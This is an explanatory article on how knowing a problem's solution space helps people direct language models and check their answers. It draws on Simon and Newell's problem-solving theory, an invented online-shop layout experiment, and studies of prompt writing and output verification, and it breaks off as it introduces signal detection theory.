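# How knowing the range of possible solutions helps people direct and check language models

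## Solution spaces and what it means to know one

The solution space of a problem is the set of possible answers to it, together with the ways those answers differ and the conditions an acceptable one must meet. The idea comes from the psychology of problem solving. It matters when using artificial intelligence (AI) because a person who gives a task to an AI system has to say which of the possible answers they want and then judge the one they get.

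A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt, which is the text a user gives it. The reply may be a letter, a summary or working code. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system, with little instruction between steps. A shop owner could ask a model to write one paragraph of a sales report, or give an agent the sales records and come back when the whole report is ready.

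In both cases the machine produces the output. The person directs the model by telling it what to produce, in the first request and in later corrections, and checks the output by judging whether it is correct and fit for its purpose. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. One described a role that had moved to "orchestrating work streams and evaluating outcomes", but only 12.4% of the answers concerned new work of this kind, while 45% described familiar work done faster. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a wider move toward defining goals, evaluating outcomes and intervening when necessary, as AI systems take over more of the execution. Access to the tools does not bring about this change by itself. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive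 Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time but showed no detectable change in their mix of tasks.

### From problem spaces to solution spaces

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell argued in their article *Human Problem Solving* that people search a problem space when they do not already know the answer to a problem. Each point in the space is a state of knowledge, meaning everything the person knows about the problem at that moment. Operators are the actions that lead from one state to the next. The search also needs a goal test, which is a way to tell whether a candidate answer solves the problem. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described the task as generating possible solutions, one after another, until one passes the test that defines the problem.

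One of their examples is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. That leaves nine letters and nine digits, or 362,880 possible assignments. An operator here assigns a digit to a letter, and the goal test is whether the addition is correct. Someone trying five assignments a minute would need about a month, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less, because the columns rule out most of the options. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T must be 0, with 1 to carry. A solver who always works next on the column with the fewest unknowns can determine six of the letters without guessing. Someone who is given the answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, only has to do the addition to check it.

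Simon and Newell distinguish the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is how a particular person represents it. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a tennis club has 109 entrants for a knockout tournament and wants to pair them so that they play as few matches as possible. One person might start comparing possible draws, though there are far too many to compare. Another might notice that each match eliminates exactly one player, so every draw takes 108 matches and no search is needed.

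*The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes a problem space as a representation of the possible solutions a solver might consider, built from the solver's picture of the problem, the goal, and the actions the solver will consider. A solution space keeps the possible solutions and the test for them but leaves out the steps in between, because the language model now takes those steps. The solution space is a property of the problem, and a person's knowledge of it may be partial or mistaken. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) also applies the term to language models when describing the gap between what users first intend and a prompt that would achieve it.

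Someone who knows a solution space still has to search it for the answer. Simon and Newell rejected the objection that the real work is over once a person has settled on a problem space. If it were, they replied, anyone who had solved one puzzle would find the second of its kind trivial, and the people they observed did not. A person can therefore know a solution space well and still have good reason to hand the search to a machine.

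### Problems whose goal is not fixed in advance

The letter puzzle is unusually tidy. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what a problem needs to count as well structured. It needs a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between and every permitted move. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must accurately predict the effects of those actions. All this must take only a practicable amount of computation. An ill-structured problem fails at least one of these requirements.

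Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At the outset, the architect has no definite test for whether a house is good. Nobody can list every possible structure and material either; Simon's own examples include field stone, camel's hides and ice. The client mentions a budget and a number of rooms, and most of the other requirements come from the architect's memory and reference books as the work goes on. Designing the whole house is therefore an ill-structured problem, though designing the heating system is fairly well structured once the architect has decided what temperature it must hold and in what weather.

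Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and suggested that well-structured problems are just ill-structured ones that somebody has prepared for a solver. Chess, for example, has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it from most positions, so players rely on rough evaluations and revise them when the opponent replies. Writing a prompt prepares a problem in Simon's sense, because the writer settles some points and leaves others open, knowingly or not.

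### Four parts of knowing a solution space

Architects have several kinds of knowledge that also apply to the tasks people give to language models. They know which options exist, such as the fuels and distribution systems that could heat a house. They know how the options differ, for example that houses vary in style, number of storeys, and type of frame and sheathing, and that someone must decide each of these early. They know the conditions an answer must meet, such as keeping the house at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. They also know how answers usually go wrong. Roofs leak, doors stick, foundations settle, partitions let noise through, and a late change to one component undoes a decision about another.

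A person can know any of these without knowing the rest. A client may know the exact budget, which is a condition, but have no idea of the options. Someone who has lived under a leaking flat roof knows one failure very well but may be unable to name another kind of roof. A reader of a builder's catalogue can find hundreds of options in it but not learn which differences matter. Professionals have gaps too. Simon notes that an architect may know a relevant criterion but never apply it, because nothing during the design process brings it to mind. In large projects, the knowledge may be spread across many people. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments settled the final details and discovered late in the process that their requirements overlapped.

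### The shop case

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. An online shop wants to know whether a new page layout raises sales. It randomly assigns 1,000 customers to the two layouts, 500 to the old and 500 to the new, and records ten visits per customer. The file has 10,000 rows, one for each visit. The owner gives the file to a language model and asks whether the new layout raised sales.

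The question sounds as if it had one answer, but many different analyses would fit it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, call a point where an analyst must pick between two or more defensible options a fork, and a complete path through the forks a specification. The usual forks in data analysis, as *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) lists them, include whether to exclude extreme values, whether to transform variables, and whether to adjust for other factors that could influence the result. The shop faces at least these choices:

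| Choice | Options | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit to count | 10,000 visits, or 1,000 customers | How the shop assigned the layouts |
| Measure of sales | Share of customers who buy, number of orders, revenue | What the owner means by "sales" |
| Returned goods | Count them as sold, or subtract them | What the owner will use the result for |
| Very large orders | Keep, cap or remove them | Whether they are genuine, and how far a few may sway the total |
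| Earlier spending | Ignore it, or adjust for it | Whether records from before the test exist |
| Visits to include | All ten, or only the later ones | Whether first reactions to an unfamiliar page matter |

Choices like these can affect the result of an analysis more than everything else in it. Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. On the hypothesis about trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. One choice, whether to measure volume in dollars or in shares, accounted for 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread fell to a quarter of a point or less. The shop's choice between revenue and number of orders is much like this one. Either measure is defensible, and only the owner can say which one the question was about.

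The shop assigned layouts to customers, so ten visits by one customer are not ten separate trials of a layout: an eager buyer raises the results of all ten. An analysis that treats the visits as separate makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Gao and Xiao found a similar mistake when they had agents re-examine ten studies from a leading management journal. In one study, the calculation of uncertainty grouped the data more finely than the level at which the treatment was assigned, and the agent responsible for validity rated that choice invalid. Across the specifications that passed, the effect had the published direction in 95%, but it was also statistically significant in only 3%.

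So the owner can choose between revenue and orders but not between visits and customers, and someone who knows only the list of options cannot see that difference. As in house-building, a person can have one part of the knowledge without the others. The owner may know that customers return a third of what they buy, and so that returns must be subtracted from the total, but may never have thought about the unit of analysis. A statistics student may get the unit right and forget about returns.

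The table is also incomplete. Bertran and colleagues (2026) found in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that AI analysts with different methodological leanings reached different yet defensible conclusions from identical data. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), when the researchers sorted the analysts' choices by a fixed list, about a third of the 1,120 items they had recovered were not on it, and in at least one case a missing choice shifted the conclusion.

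### Domain knowledge and the two claims

Knowledge of a solution space is part of domain knowledge, which is what a person knows about the subject of the task rather than about the AI system. For the shop, this includes the statistics of experiments and the habits of its customers. An expert has a lot of domain knowledge relative to the task and a novice has little, so the amount that makes someone an expert depends on the task. In *Problem Solving*, Öllinger and Goel give the example of asking what 3 × 4 makes. Most adults recall the answer without effort, a seven-year-old has to work it out, and a two-year-old does not recognize that they have been asked a question.

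A job title is therefore a poor substitute for the definition. The shop's data analyst may never have run an experiment, which would make them a novice at this one. The developers whom Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed included back-end engineers (who build the parts of a program that users do not see) now doing front-end work with AI's help. A developer could also keep the title after losing the knowledge. The same researchers warn of "hollow orchestrators", developers who go on approving work that they can no longer judge.

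General ability, such as quick reasoning, applies across tasks, but a person can have it without knowing that this shop's customers return a third of their purchases. Familiarity with AI is separate from both general ability and knowledge of the task. It covers how a model responds to different wordings, what it can do and where it tends to fail. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish the thinking that a task requires, whatever the technology, from a user's mental model of the system. A person may be strong in one and weak in the other, and experiments would have to show which matters more in practice.

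Two claims about domain knowledge need testing. The first is that people who know the solution space can direct a language model by asking for the right answer, because they know which points to settle and what to say about them. The second is that they can check the model's output by noticing when something is wrong or something needed is missing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly separates judgment, meaning knowing what to want and what counts as success, from the skill of evaluating output. If the claim about directing holds, an analyst who knows experiments and the shop will ask the model to compare revenue per customer, after returns. If the claim about checking holds, the same analyst will question that number when a report gives its sample size as 10,000.

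## How knowing the options improves a request

A prompt rules out some of the possible answers to a problem. Where it leaves a point open, the model makes its own choice, called a default. If the shop's owner asks only whether the new layout raised sales, then to produce a number, the model must choose what to measure, which visits to include, and whether to count returned goods. An owner who knows the options can decide which of these choices to make in the request and which to leave to the model.

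### Narrowing, with numbers

For simplicity, suppose the shop's analysis involves seven choices with two options each. Six come from the table of choices, with only two options kept where the table lists three. The seventh is whether to average over all customers or only those who bought something. Together they allow 2⁷ = 128 analyses. Each choice the owner makes halves the number of analyses left and so supplies one bit of information. Specifying a single analysis therefore takes seven bits.

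The owner might ask the model to compare average revenue per customer under the two layouts, over all ten visits, counting customers who bought nothing as zero. This request settles four two-way choices: the unit, the measure, the visits and the customers. The three remaining choices are how to treat returned goods, very large orders and earlier spending, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible analyses.

A request is underspecified if it fits several different answers and the user would not accept all of them. The owner's request is complete if any of the eight answers would do. If the owner would reject the four that count returned goods as sold, the request is underspecified, and the result depends on the model's default.

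Suppose the model's default for returns has a 0.2 probability of suiting the owner, and its defaults for large orders and earlier spending each have a 0.9 probability. The probability for returns is low because the model has no information indicating that this shop's customers send back a third of what they buy. If the three defaults are independent, the probability that the whole analysis suits the owner is the product of the probabilities for the choices the owner leaves open.

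| What the owner adds to the request | Chance that the analysis suits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16% |
| Large orders | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Large orders and earlier spending | 20% |
| Returns | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |

Each of the three choices is worth one bit, yet settling returns adds 65 percentage points, while settling the other two together adds about four. In general, correctly settling a choice whose default suits the owner with probability *p* multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/*p*, which is 5 for returns and about 1.1 for each of the others. The difference remains large however the defaults are linked, because an owner who leaves out returns succeeds at most 20% of the time, and one who mentions only returns succeeds at least 80% of the time. The gain comes from knowing which default is likely to be wrong, and a longer request that doesn't address that default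 gains very little.

That requires knowing that returns matter in this shop and that the model probably won't subtract them. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes prompt writing as a trade-off: writers want a correct result with as little description as possible, so they have to guess what the model will infer and what they have to spell out. Domain knowledge should help with the guess, because someone who knows the usual practice in a field can also see where their own case differs from it.

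*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes GPTCoach, a language model that coaches people to be more physically active. Health experts told its developers in interviews that a good coach holds back unsolicited advice and helps clients work out their own goals and obstacles, whereas a standard chatbot does the reverse. The developers built GPTCoach around the experts' approach instead of the obvious design, which is to give the model a user's data and have it produce advice. Trained experts who later read its conversations judged over 93% of its conversational strategies consistent with that approach or neutral. Someone who had never coached anyone might not have realized that there was an alternative to giving advice.

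### The gulf of envisioning

Owners may also not know what they want until they try to write it down. Donald Norman, a design researcher, described two difficulties people have with any device. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make the device do something, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting what it did. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because people can ask for things in ordinary language, but create a gulf of envisioning. This is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates how the model could produce a good result.

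In their example, someone who asks only for a toast for Taylor will probably get something generic. In a fuller request, the writer explains that Taylor is their best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, and that the speech should last about five minutes and be warm, with a humorous twist and a good wish for the golf course. Nobody could guess most of these details from the short request. The writer already knew them but had to realise that they belonged in the prompt.

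Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps:

- **The capability gap** is not knowing what the model can do, and so how to frame a goal it can achieve. The shop's owner may not realise that the model could adjust for what customers spent before the test.
- **The instruction gap** is not knowing how to tell the model what one wants. The owner may want a fair comparison but have no idea which details make a comparison fair.
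- **The intentionality gap** is not knowing what output to expect. The owner may never have seen a good analysis of an experiment, and so may not think to ask how uncertain the estimate is.

Familiarity with AI helps most with the first gap. Domain knowledge helps with the other two, because people who have it know which details matter and what a good result looks like. It also helps people form the intention in the first place, a step that research on computer interfaces had mostly taken for granted. Even setting an alarm clock takes more than knowing how the clock works. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that people first have to work out when they must leave, how long they need to get ready and how long the commute takes.

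A user who starts with a vague prompt can still correct the result draft by draft. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this to a game of Twenty Questions or Hot or Cold, and warn that it is slow for long outputs. It can also end at a local optimum, an answer that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one option among about a million, but only if each answer rules out half of the remaining options. A person who doesn't know how the options differ can't say which half to rule out, even if they can say that a draft feels wrong.

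### Words or facts

Experts might write better requests simply because they know the right words, rather than because of the content they include. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, asked people to name things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. A program that recognised only its designer's favourite term would therefore fail most people on their first try. Language models accept many words for the same thing, but they learned much from text by professionals, so a beginner's wording could still mislead them.

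Programming is a good way to separate the two explanations, because a computer can test the result. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 students at three American institutions who had completed a single programming course. Each student tried eight of 48 problems. They saw example inputs with the correct outputs, rather than a written description they could copy, and wrote a prompt for a language model in their own words. The researchers' platform then tested the model's code and reported whether it worked. Students struggled even though they had this help and the problems were at their level, and many blamed their wording.

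Lucchetti and colleagues tested that explanation on 1,749 prompts by 80 students from the experiment. One problem was to write a function, total_bill, that takes a grocery list and a sales tax rate and returns the amount due. In one example, six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50 come to 14.43, and a 7% tax brings the bill to 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. One student's first prompt correctly told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add up the results and apply the tax, but the code failed. The student then added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, and the new code passed every test.

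For each problem, experienced programming teachers listed the facts that a prompt should contain, usually three to six. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they included all of these facts and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some of the incomplete prompts that succeeded had copied the expected answers into the code, and in others the function's name supplied the missing fact, so 40% probably overstates how well incomplete prompts work. When complete prompts failed, the cause was usually an ambiguity. For example, one student wrote "if the key is a planet" in a task about a dictionary, a table that stores each entry under a key. The dictionary was called planets, and the model's code checked only whether the key was in it.

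Lucchetti and colleagues measured the effect of vocabulary by swapping technical terms in 953 of the prompts for other words that students use, one concept at a time, and having a model write code from both versions. Replacing students' non-standard terms with the correct ones brought no reliable improvement in any category. But success fell when "set" replaced "list", and when "print" or "display" replaced "return". In Python, the language the students were using, a set is a different kind of object from a list, and printing a value is a different action from returning it. These substitutions did harm because they named a different option in the solution space, whereas "whole number" is only a less formal term for "integer".

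The students' corrections followed a similar pattern. Some students got stuck in cycles, where they changed the prompt and got code that failed in a way they had already seen. These students eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students who never got into a cycle. One student working on the grocery bill began with most of the facts but no rounding rule. The student reworded the prompt, added detail about the list, which the prompt already described well, supplied a different missing fact, and then gave up. Many others had reached the same point and finished by adding the rounding rule. Across all the problems, three-quarters of the edits inside cycles only rephrased or adjusted facts that were already there. Of the 44 attempts that broke out of a cycle, 33 did so by adding a fact or by adding detail to one.

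The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about facts, because the researchers changed the wording while keeping the rest of each prompt fixed, but did not add or remove facts in the same way. Students who left something out may have understood the problem less well or had a harder problem, and either could explain part of the gap between 86% and 40%. The teachers also based their lists partly on what successful prompts contained, so it is less surprising that prompts with everything on the list succeeded.

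The models are also old. The students wrote prompts for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, in early 2023, and the vocabulary tests used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024. Lucchetti and colleagues found that the students' prompts remained hard for the newer models. A model from 2026 might well round a grocery bill to the cent without being told, since the function's name indicates what the number is for. The exact percentages are therefore out of date, but the distinction between a missing word and a missing fact does not depend on the model.

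*What You Say = What You Want?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 30 novices. The group that practised stating clear and complete requirements improved its performance by 20%, while the group given conventional training in prompt writing improved by 1%. The sample was small, and learning to state requirements is different from learning a subject. Still, the trial is better evidence than the students' prompts that what a request contains can improve the result, because random assignment avoids the worry that better students simply write fuller prompts.

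### General directions and specific knowledge

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied how much a request tells the model about the problem. They gave AI agents tasks in which one program, the prover, has to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. For example, the prover might claim that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which network it was. If the structures differ, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

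The researchers took 40 tasks in which the prover and verifier exchange several messages, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra on them without a hint and with each of three kinds of hint. The "engineer" hint covered good working habits, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving enough time to submit. The "student" hint named a general approach to the type of problem. For the networks, this was to find an invariant, a property that stays the same when the names change, such as the number of triangles. The "expert" hint described how the particular networks had been built, which local structure to recover from them, and what to calculate from it.

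| Hint | Tasks passed, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Engineer | 14 |
| Student | 9 |
| Expert | 22 |

The student hint had some effect that the totals don't show. With it, the model's basic method was inadequate in 18 tasks, down from 24, but the model failed despite having roughly the right method in 13, up from 7. Knowing that an invariant is needed still leaves a great many to try, and the expert hint ruled out most of them. The expert hint's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since three separate runs without hints passed an average of 9.3 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

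Shu and colleagues wrote the hints themselves to simulate engineers, students and experts, and they tested only one model this way. The expert hint also described a structure that the researchers had built into the artificial tasks and then hidden from the model. A mathematician working on a natural problem seldom has anyone to tell them how it was made. The shop's owner is in a better position, because knowing that customers return a third of their purchases is much like knowing how the data came about. The experiment supports giving a model specific knowledge of the case at hand, but it provides less evidence about what a general education in the subject would add.

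### Steering by expectation

A much-discussed conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT shows an expert at work. They discussed the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn several complex numbers into the same number of new ones. The Jacobian determinant is an expression built from a map's derivatives. If it is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed near any given point. The conjecture was that the map can then be reversed everywhere at once. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions.

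The counterexample is easy to check. As Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so the output does not determine the input. Tao was puzzled about why such a map should exist at all. A general polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, yet all 1,329 other coefficients that the determinant could have had are zero. Checking the counterexample settles whether it works, but many different explanations of it could be correct, and Tao wanted one that used relatively little algebraic geometry and left as few of these "miracles" as possible.

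Tao published the conversation under the title *Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*. *Brute intelligence*, a commentary by benn, includes two of the messages. In one, Tao observes that stretching one variable by a factor λ rescales the three outputs by λ⁻², λ⁻¹ and λ. This seems to reduce the three-dimensional determinant to a kind of two-dimensional one, and Tao asks whether there is a general theory of such determinants and why those particular powers appear. In the other, Tao asks why a determinant that is simple in five dimensions stays simple after a reduction to three, and adds, "I would have expected some sort of Schur's complement type operation to appear." A Schur complement is a standard way of reducing a large matrix to a smaller one.

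Tao's last remark, about the Schur complement, narrows the request without telling the model what to answer. Many different replies would fit a bare question about why the construction works, but now a good reply has to find a Schur complement in the calculation or explain why there isn't one. To write such a remark, a person needs to know what usually happens in calculations of this kind.

In *LLMs reward expertise*, the software engineer Goedecke uses Tao's conversation with a model to argue that knowledge of the subject is the most important skill in prompting. Tao's messages are short and respond to the gist of each reply. When a result looks wrong, Tao tends to say that it is more complicated than hoped, without contradicting the model outright. Tao also suggests new formulations and almost never follows the model's advice about where to go next. Goedecke reports that the model's replies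 are much more concise than those it gives him about mathematics, and suggests that it picks up the user's level from the questions. He thinks copying Tao's style would not be enough, because the hard part is finding the relevant idea in a long reply and noticing what looks odd.

Similarly, Goedecke finds that familiarity with a particular program helps him more in his own work than a deep general understanding of software. He can ask whether the program already does something, or whether a proposed change could be simpler. This fits the proof experiment, in which hints about a particular case helped far more than general ones. But Tao's conversation has no comparison group, so nobody knows how far a less knowledgeable person would have got with the same model, or how much of Tao's success came from general ability.

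In the same week, according to benn, another mathematician, Dmitry Rybin, used ChatGPT to disprove a different conjecture with almost no steering, sending only four short messages. Rybin began by telling the model to make a breakthrough. The other messages were instructions to continue, to have a clear strategy, and to stop offering partial results and find a "complete unconditional counterexample". As benn remarks, it takes some mathematics to know of the conjecture and much more to evaluate the model's attempts, but the messages themselves contain hardly any.

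Rybin had less left to specify than Tao did. It is clear exactly what would refute a conjecture, so Rybin had a well-structured problem in Simon's sense, and three words were enough to describe an acceptable answer. The model could search among candidates and test each one without further help. There is no such test for an explanation that satisfies Tao, or for the shop's question about sales, at least until the owner has said what counts as a sale. Domain knowledge should therefore add most to requests whose goal the user has not fully stated.

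### What a stronger model can infer

In their survey, Ziems and colleagues describe users who consistently leave out details the model needs, and they conclude that neither better models nor better interfaces will solve this problem alone. Detailed requests may still become less important as models keep getting better at guessing what people mean. Ziems and colleagues agree that further training can help models interpret underspecified prompts, and they note that some researchers are giving models more information about their users so that people can convey more with a short prompt.

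Suppose a stronger model in the shop case raises the probability of a suitable default for returns from 0.2 to 0.6, perhaps because it has learned that online shops often have many returns, and raises the other two probabilities to 0.99. A request that mentions none of the three points then works 59% of the time instead of 16%. Mentioning returns raises that to 98%, so the owner's knowledge adds 39 percentage points, down from 65. The objection is right that the advantage shrinks. It shrinks most on points of common practice, such as rounding a bill to the cent, because a model can learn those from other people's work.

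Other points depend on facts that are not in the prompt, the data or the model's training. If the sales file does not record returns, the model can't deduce that a third of the goods came back. It would have to check the shop's other records or ask the owner. The same is true of preferences, because even a model that understands statistics perfectly can't tell from that knowledge whether the owner cares about revenue or the number of orders.

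### When detail shuts out a better answer

A request can also be too specific. Each choice a user specifies rules out answers, some of which may be better than anything the user had in mind, and a wrong choice can make the result worse than if the user had said nothing. Suppose the owner has mentioned returns, which gives an 81% chance of a suitable analysis, and then also insists on removing large orders. If the owner is right about this with probability 0.7, while the model's default would have been suitable with probability 0.9, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Specifying a choice helps only when the user is more likely to be right about it than the default is. This is true of fewer choices for novices than for experts, so advice to "be specific" can harm novices.

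Experts can still overlook alternatives. Subramonyam and colleagues note that people tend to fixate on the first examples they see, which interferes with exploring other options. An expert's usual method can have the same effect if the expert writes it into the prompt as a requirement.

The beginning programmers had little trouble with over-detailed prompts. Among the edits that led directly to working code, 28% added detail to a fact already in the prompt and only 4% removed detail. But each of their problems had one correct behaviour, so there was no better answer for the extra detail to rule out. The risk of ruling out a better answer is larger in design, writing and research, where the best answer may be one nobody has thought of.

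One way to limit it is to state the conditions an answer must meet and leave the means open. Simon's architect can say how warm the heating must keep the house without choosing the fuel. The shop's owner can ask for an estimate that a handful of very large orders cannot change much, without telling the model to delete every order above a certain amount. The model can then cap those orders or use a method the owner has never heard of. An owner who doesn't know whether the large orders matter can ask for the result with and without them. If the two results agree, the choice made no difference, and if they differ, the owner knows to look into it before relying on either number.

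## How knowing the options exposes errors

Once the model has answered, the user has to decide whether to accept the answer. That seems to require already knowing the right answer, in which case the user would not have needed to ask. The same puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates claims to have no idea what virtue is but offers to look for it. Meno asks how anyone can search for something they know nothing about and, in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, takes Meno to be arguing that people can neither propose definitions nor recognise them. A language model can propose answers for its users, but they still have to recognise a good one.

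Plato responded to the Meno paradox by concluding that all learning is remembering. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought the solution was tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argued that the paradox can be solved without tacit knowledge, and Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed. Polanyi had assumed that people who know what they are looking for have no problem left to solve. Simon replied that a person can have a test for an answer without having the answer.

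In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon compares two descriptions of a circle. The first defines it as the set of all points at the same distance from a given point. The second is an instruction to fix one arm of a compass and rotate the other until it returns to where it started. Someone who knows only the first description may not know how to draw a circle, but can measure a curve somebody else has drawn to check whether it is one. In Simon's account, posing a problem means describing its solution in the first way, and solving it means finding steps that produce something fitting that description.

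This reply works best when the test is complete, as it is for a circle or a sum. For an ill-structured problem, such as designing a house, the user has only part of a test, and a partial test works in one direction. A house that the heating can't keep at 70 degrees has failed, but a house that stays warm may still have a leaking roof. Each condition the user knows can therefore expose some wrong answers, while passing all of them proves the answer right only if the user has left no condition out. (How much work the test takes, compared with producing the answer, is a separate matter.)

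### Five ways to check

People can apply such tests in several ways, and each relies on a different part of what they know about the solution space.

| Way of checking | Example from the shop | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with what one expected | Is a 40% rise in revenue believable for a new page layout? | The usual range of answers |
| Test against stated conditions | Did the model subtract returned goods? | The conditions an answer must meet |
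| Trace claims to evidence | Do the totals in the reply match the sales file? | What counts as good evidence for the claim |
| Run the output | Does the code find a difference where there is none? | How answers usually go wrong, so as to pick a revealing case |
| Compare with rival answers | Does the result change if the unit is the customer? | Which other options exist |

Comparing an answer with what the user expected is the quickest of these methods. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using language models on tasks from their own work. One of them, a doctoral student in law, explained the advantage as having "more than basic information about the probable answers". Users who face the intentionality gap don't know what output to expect, so they have nothing to compare the answer with.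 The method also fails when the expectation is wrong, since a surprising answer may be correct.

Tracing claims to evidence takes less knowledge of the options, and a novice can often do it. One participant doubted a summary that mentioned "mind perception theory" and searched the original paper for the phrase, but found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Other participants' searches failed because the model had rephrased the source. A successful search shows only that the source supports the claim, and the source may be poor. The researchers used their knowledge of their fields to discard blogs and journals they considered weak.

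When output can be run, a computer can do part of the checking. One participant who wanted to understand a formula asked ChatGPT for a worked example, then recalculated the values in a programming environment because they didn't trust its arithmetic. Another asked both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini the same question and was somewhat reassured by a "common answer". Such agreement is weak evidence if both models tend to make the same mistake. A user who knows the options can instead ask for a specific alternative, such as the same analysis with customers as the unit.

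### What the shop's owner receives

Suppose the owner asks whether the new layout raised revenue. The model replies that revenue per visit was higher under the new layout, that the analysis covered 10,000 visits, and that the difference is statistically significant, with *z* = 2.6. *z* is the difference divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the difference would vary by chance from one test to another. If the layout had no effect, a correctly calculated *z* would be at least 2.6 away from zero about 1% of the time, and more than 1.96 away about 5% of the time. Analysts often use 1.96 as the threshold for significance.

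The model has treated the ten visits by each customer as independent. Let σ² be the variance of revenue on one visit. If the visits really were independent, the variance of a customer's total over ten visits would be 10σ². But suppose revenue on any two visits by the same customer has a correlation of ρ. The ten visits form 90 ordered pairs, each of which adds ρσ², so the variance is

10σ² + 90ρσ² = 10σ²(1 + 9ρ).

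If ρ is 0.5, the true variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the model's value. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it should be about 2.35 times as large, and *z* falls from 2.6 to about 1.1. Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero about 27% of the time, so the shop has very little evidence that the layout had an effect.

A user who knows how experiments work would question the sample size of 10,000, because the test compares only 1,000 customers. The user doesn't need to know the correlation to doubt the result, because any value above about 0.08 brings *z* below 1.96. The user can tell the model to average each customer's ten visits and compare the 500 averages under one layout with the 500 under the other, which gives a corrected *z* without estimating the correlation.

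To anyone else the reply looks sound, because most of it is. Every customer made ten visits, so the average over visits equals the average over customers, and the difference in revenue is correct. The file does have 10,000 rows, and anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get 2.6 again. The large sample looks like a strength, and the reply answers the question the owner asked. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe an "illusion of relevance" in which many participants assumed that a reply would fit their prompt because it began by paraphrasing it. One participant asked about a particular impairment, and the reply mentioned it at the top, but the results underneath were for blind people.

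Running the code can expose the mistake, but only if the user chooses the right test. The user could shuffle the layout labels among the customers, so that there is no real difference to find, and repeat the analysis many times. A sound method would report a significant difference in about 5% of the repeats. With a correlation of 0.5, the model's method would do so in about 40%. But if the user shuffled the labels among the visits, each customer's ten visits would no longer share a label, and the model's method would report a difference in only about 5% of the repeats. The user would then wrongly conclude that the method was sound. To choose the right test, the user needs to know that the shop assigned layouts to customers, and the same knowledge would let them spot the error directly.

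### Knowledge and suspicion

A person who finds many errors may know a lot, or may object to nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions from uncertain evidence, separates these two possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well a checker tells wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how ready the checker is in general to call an output wrong.

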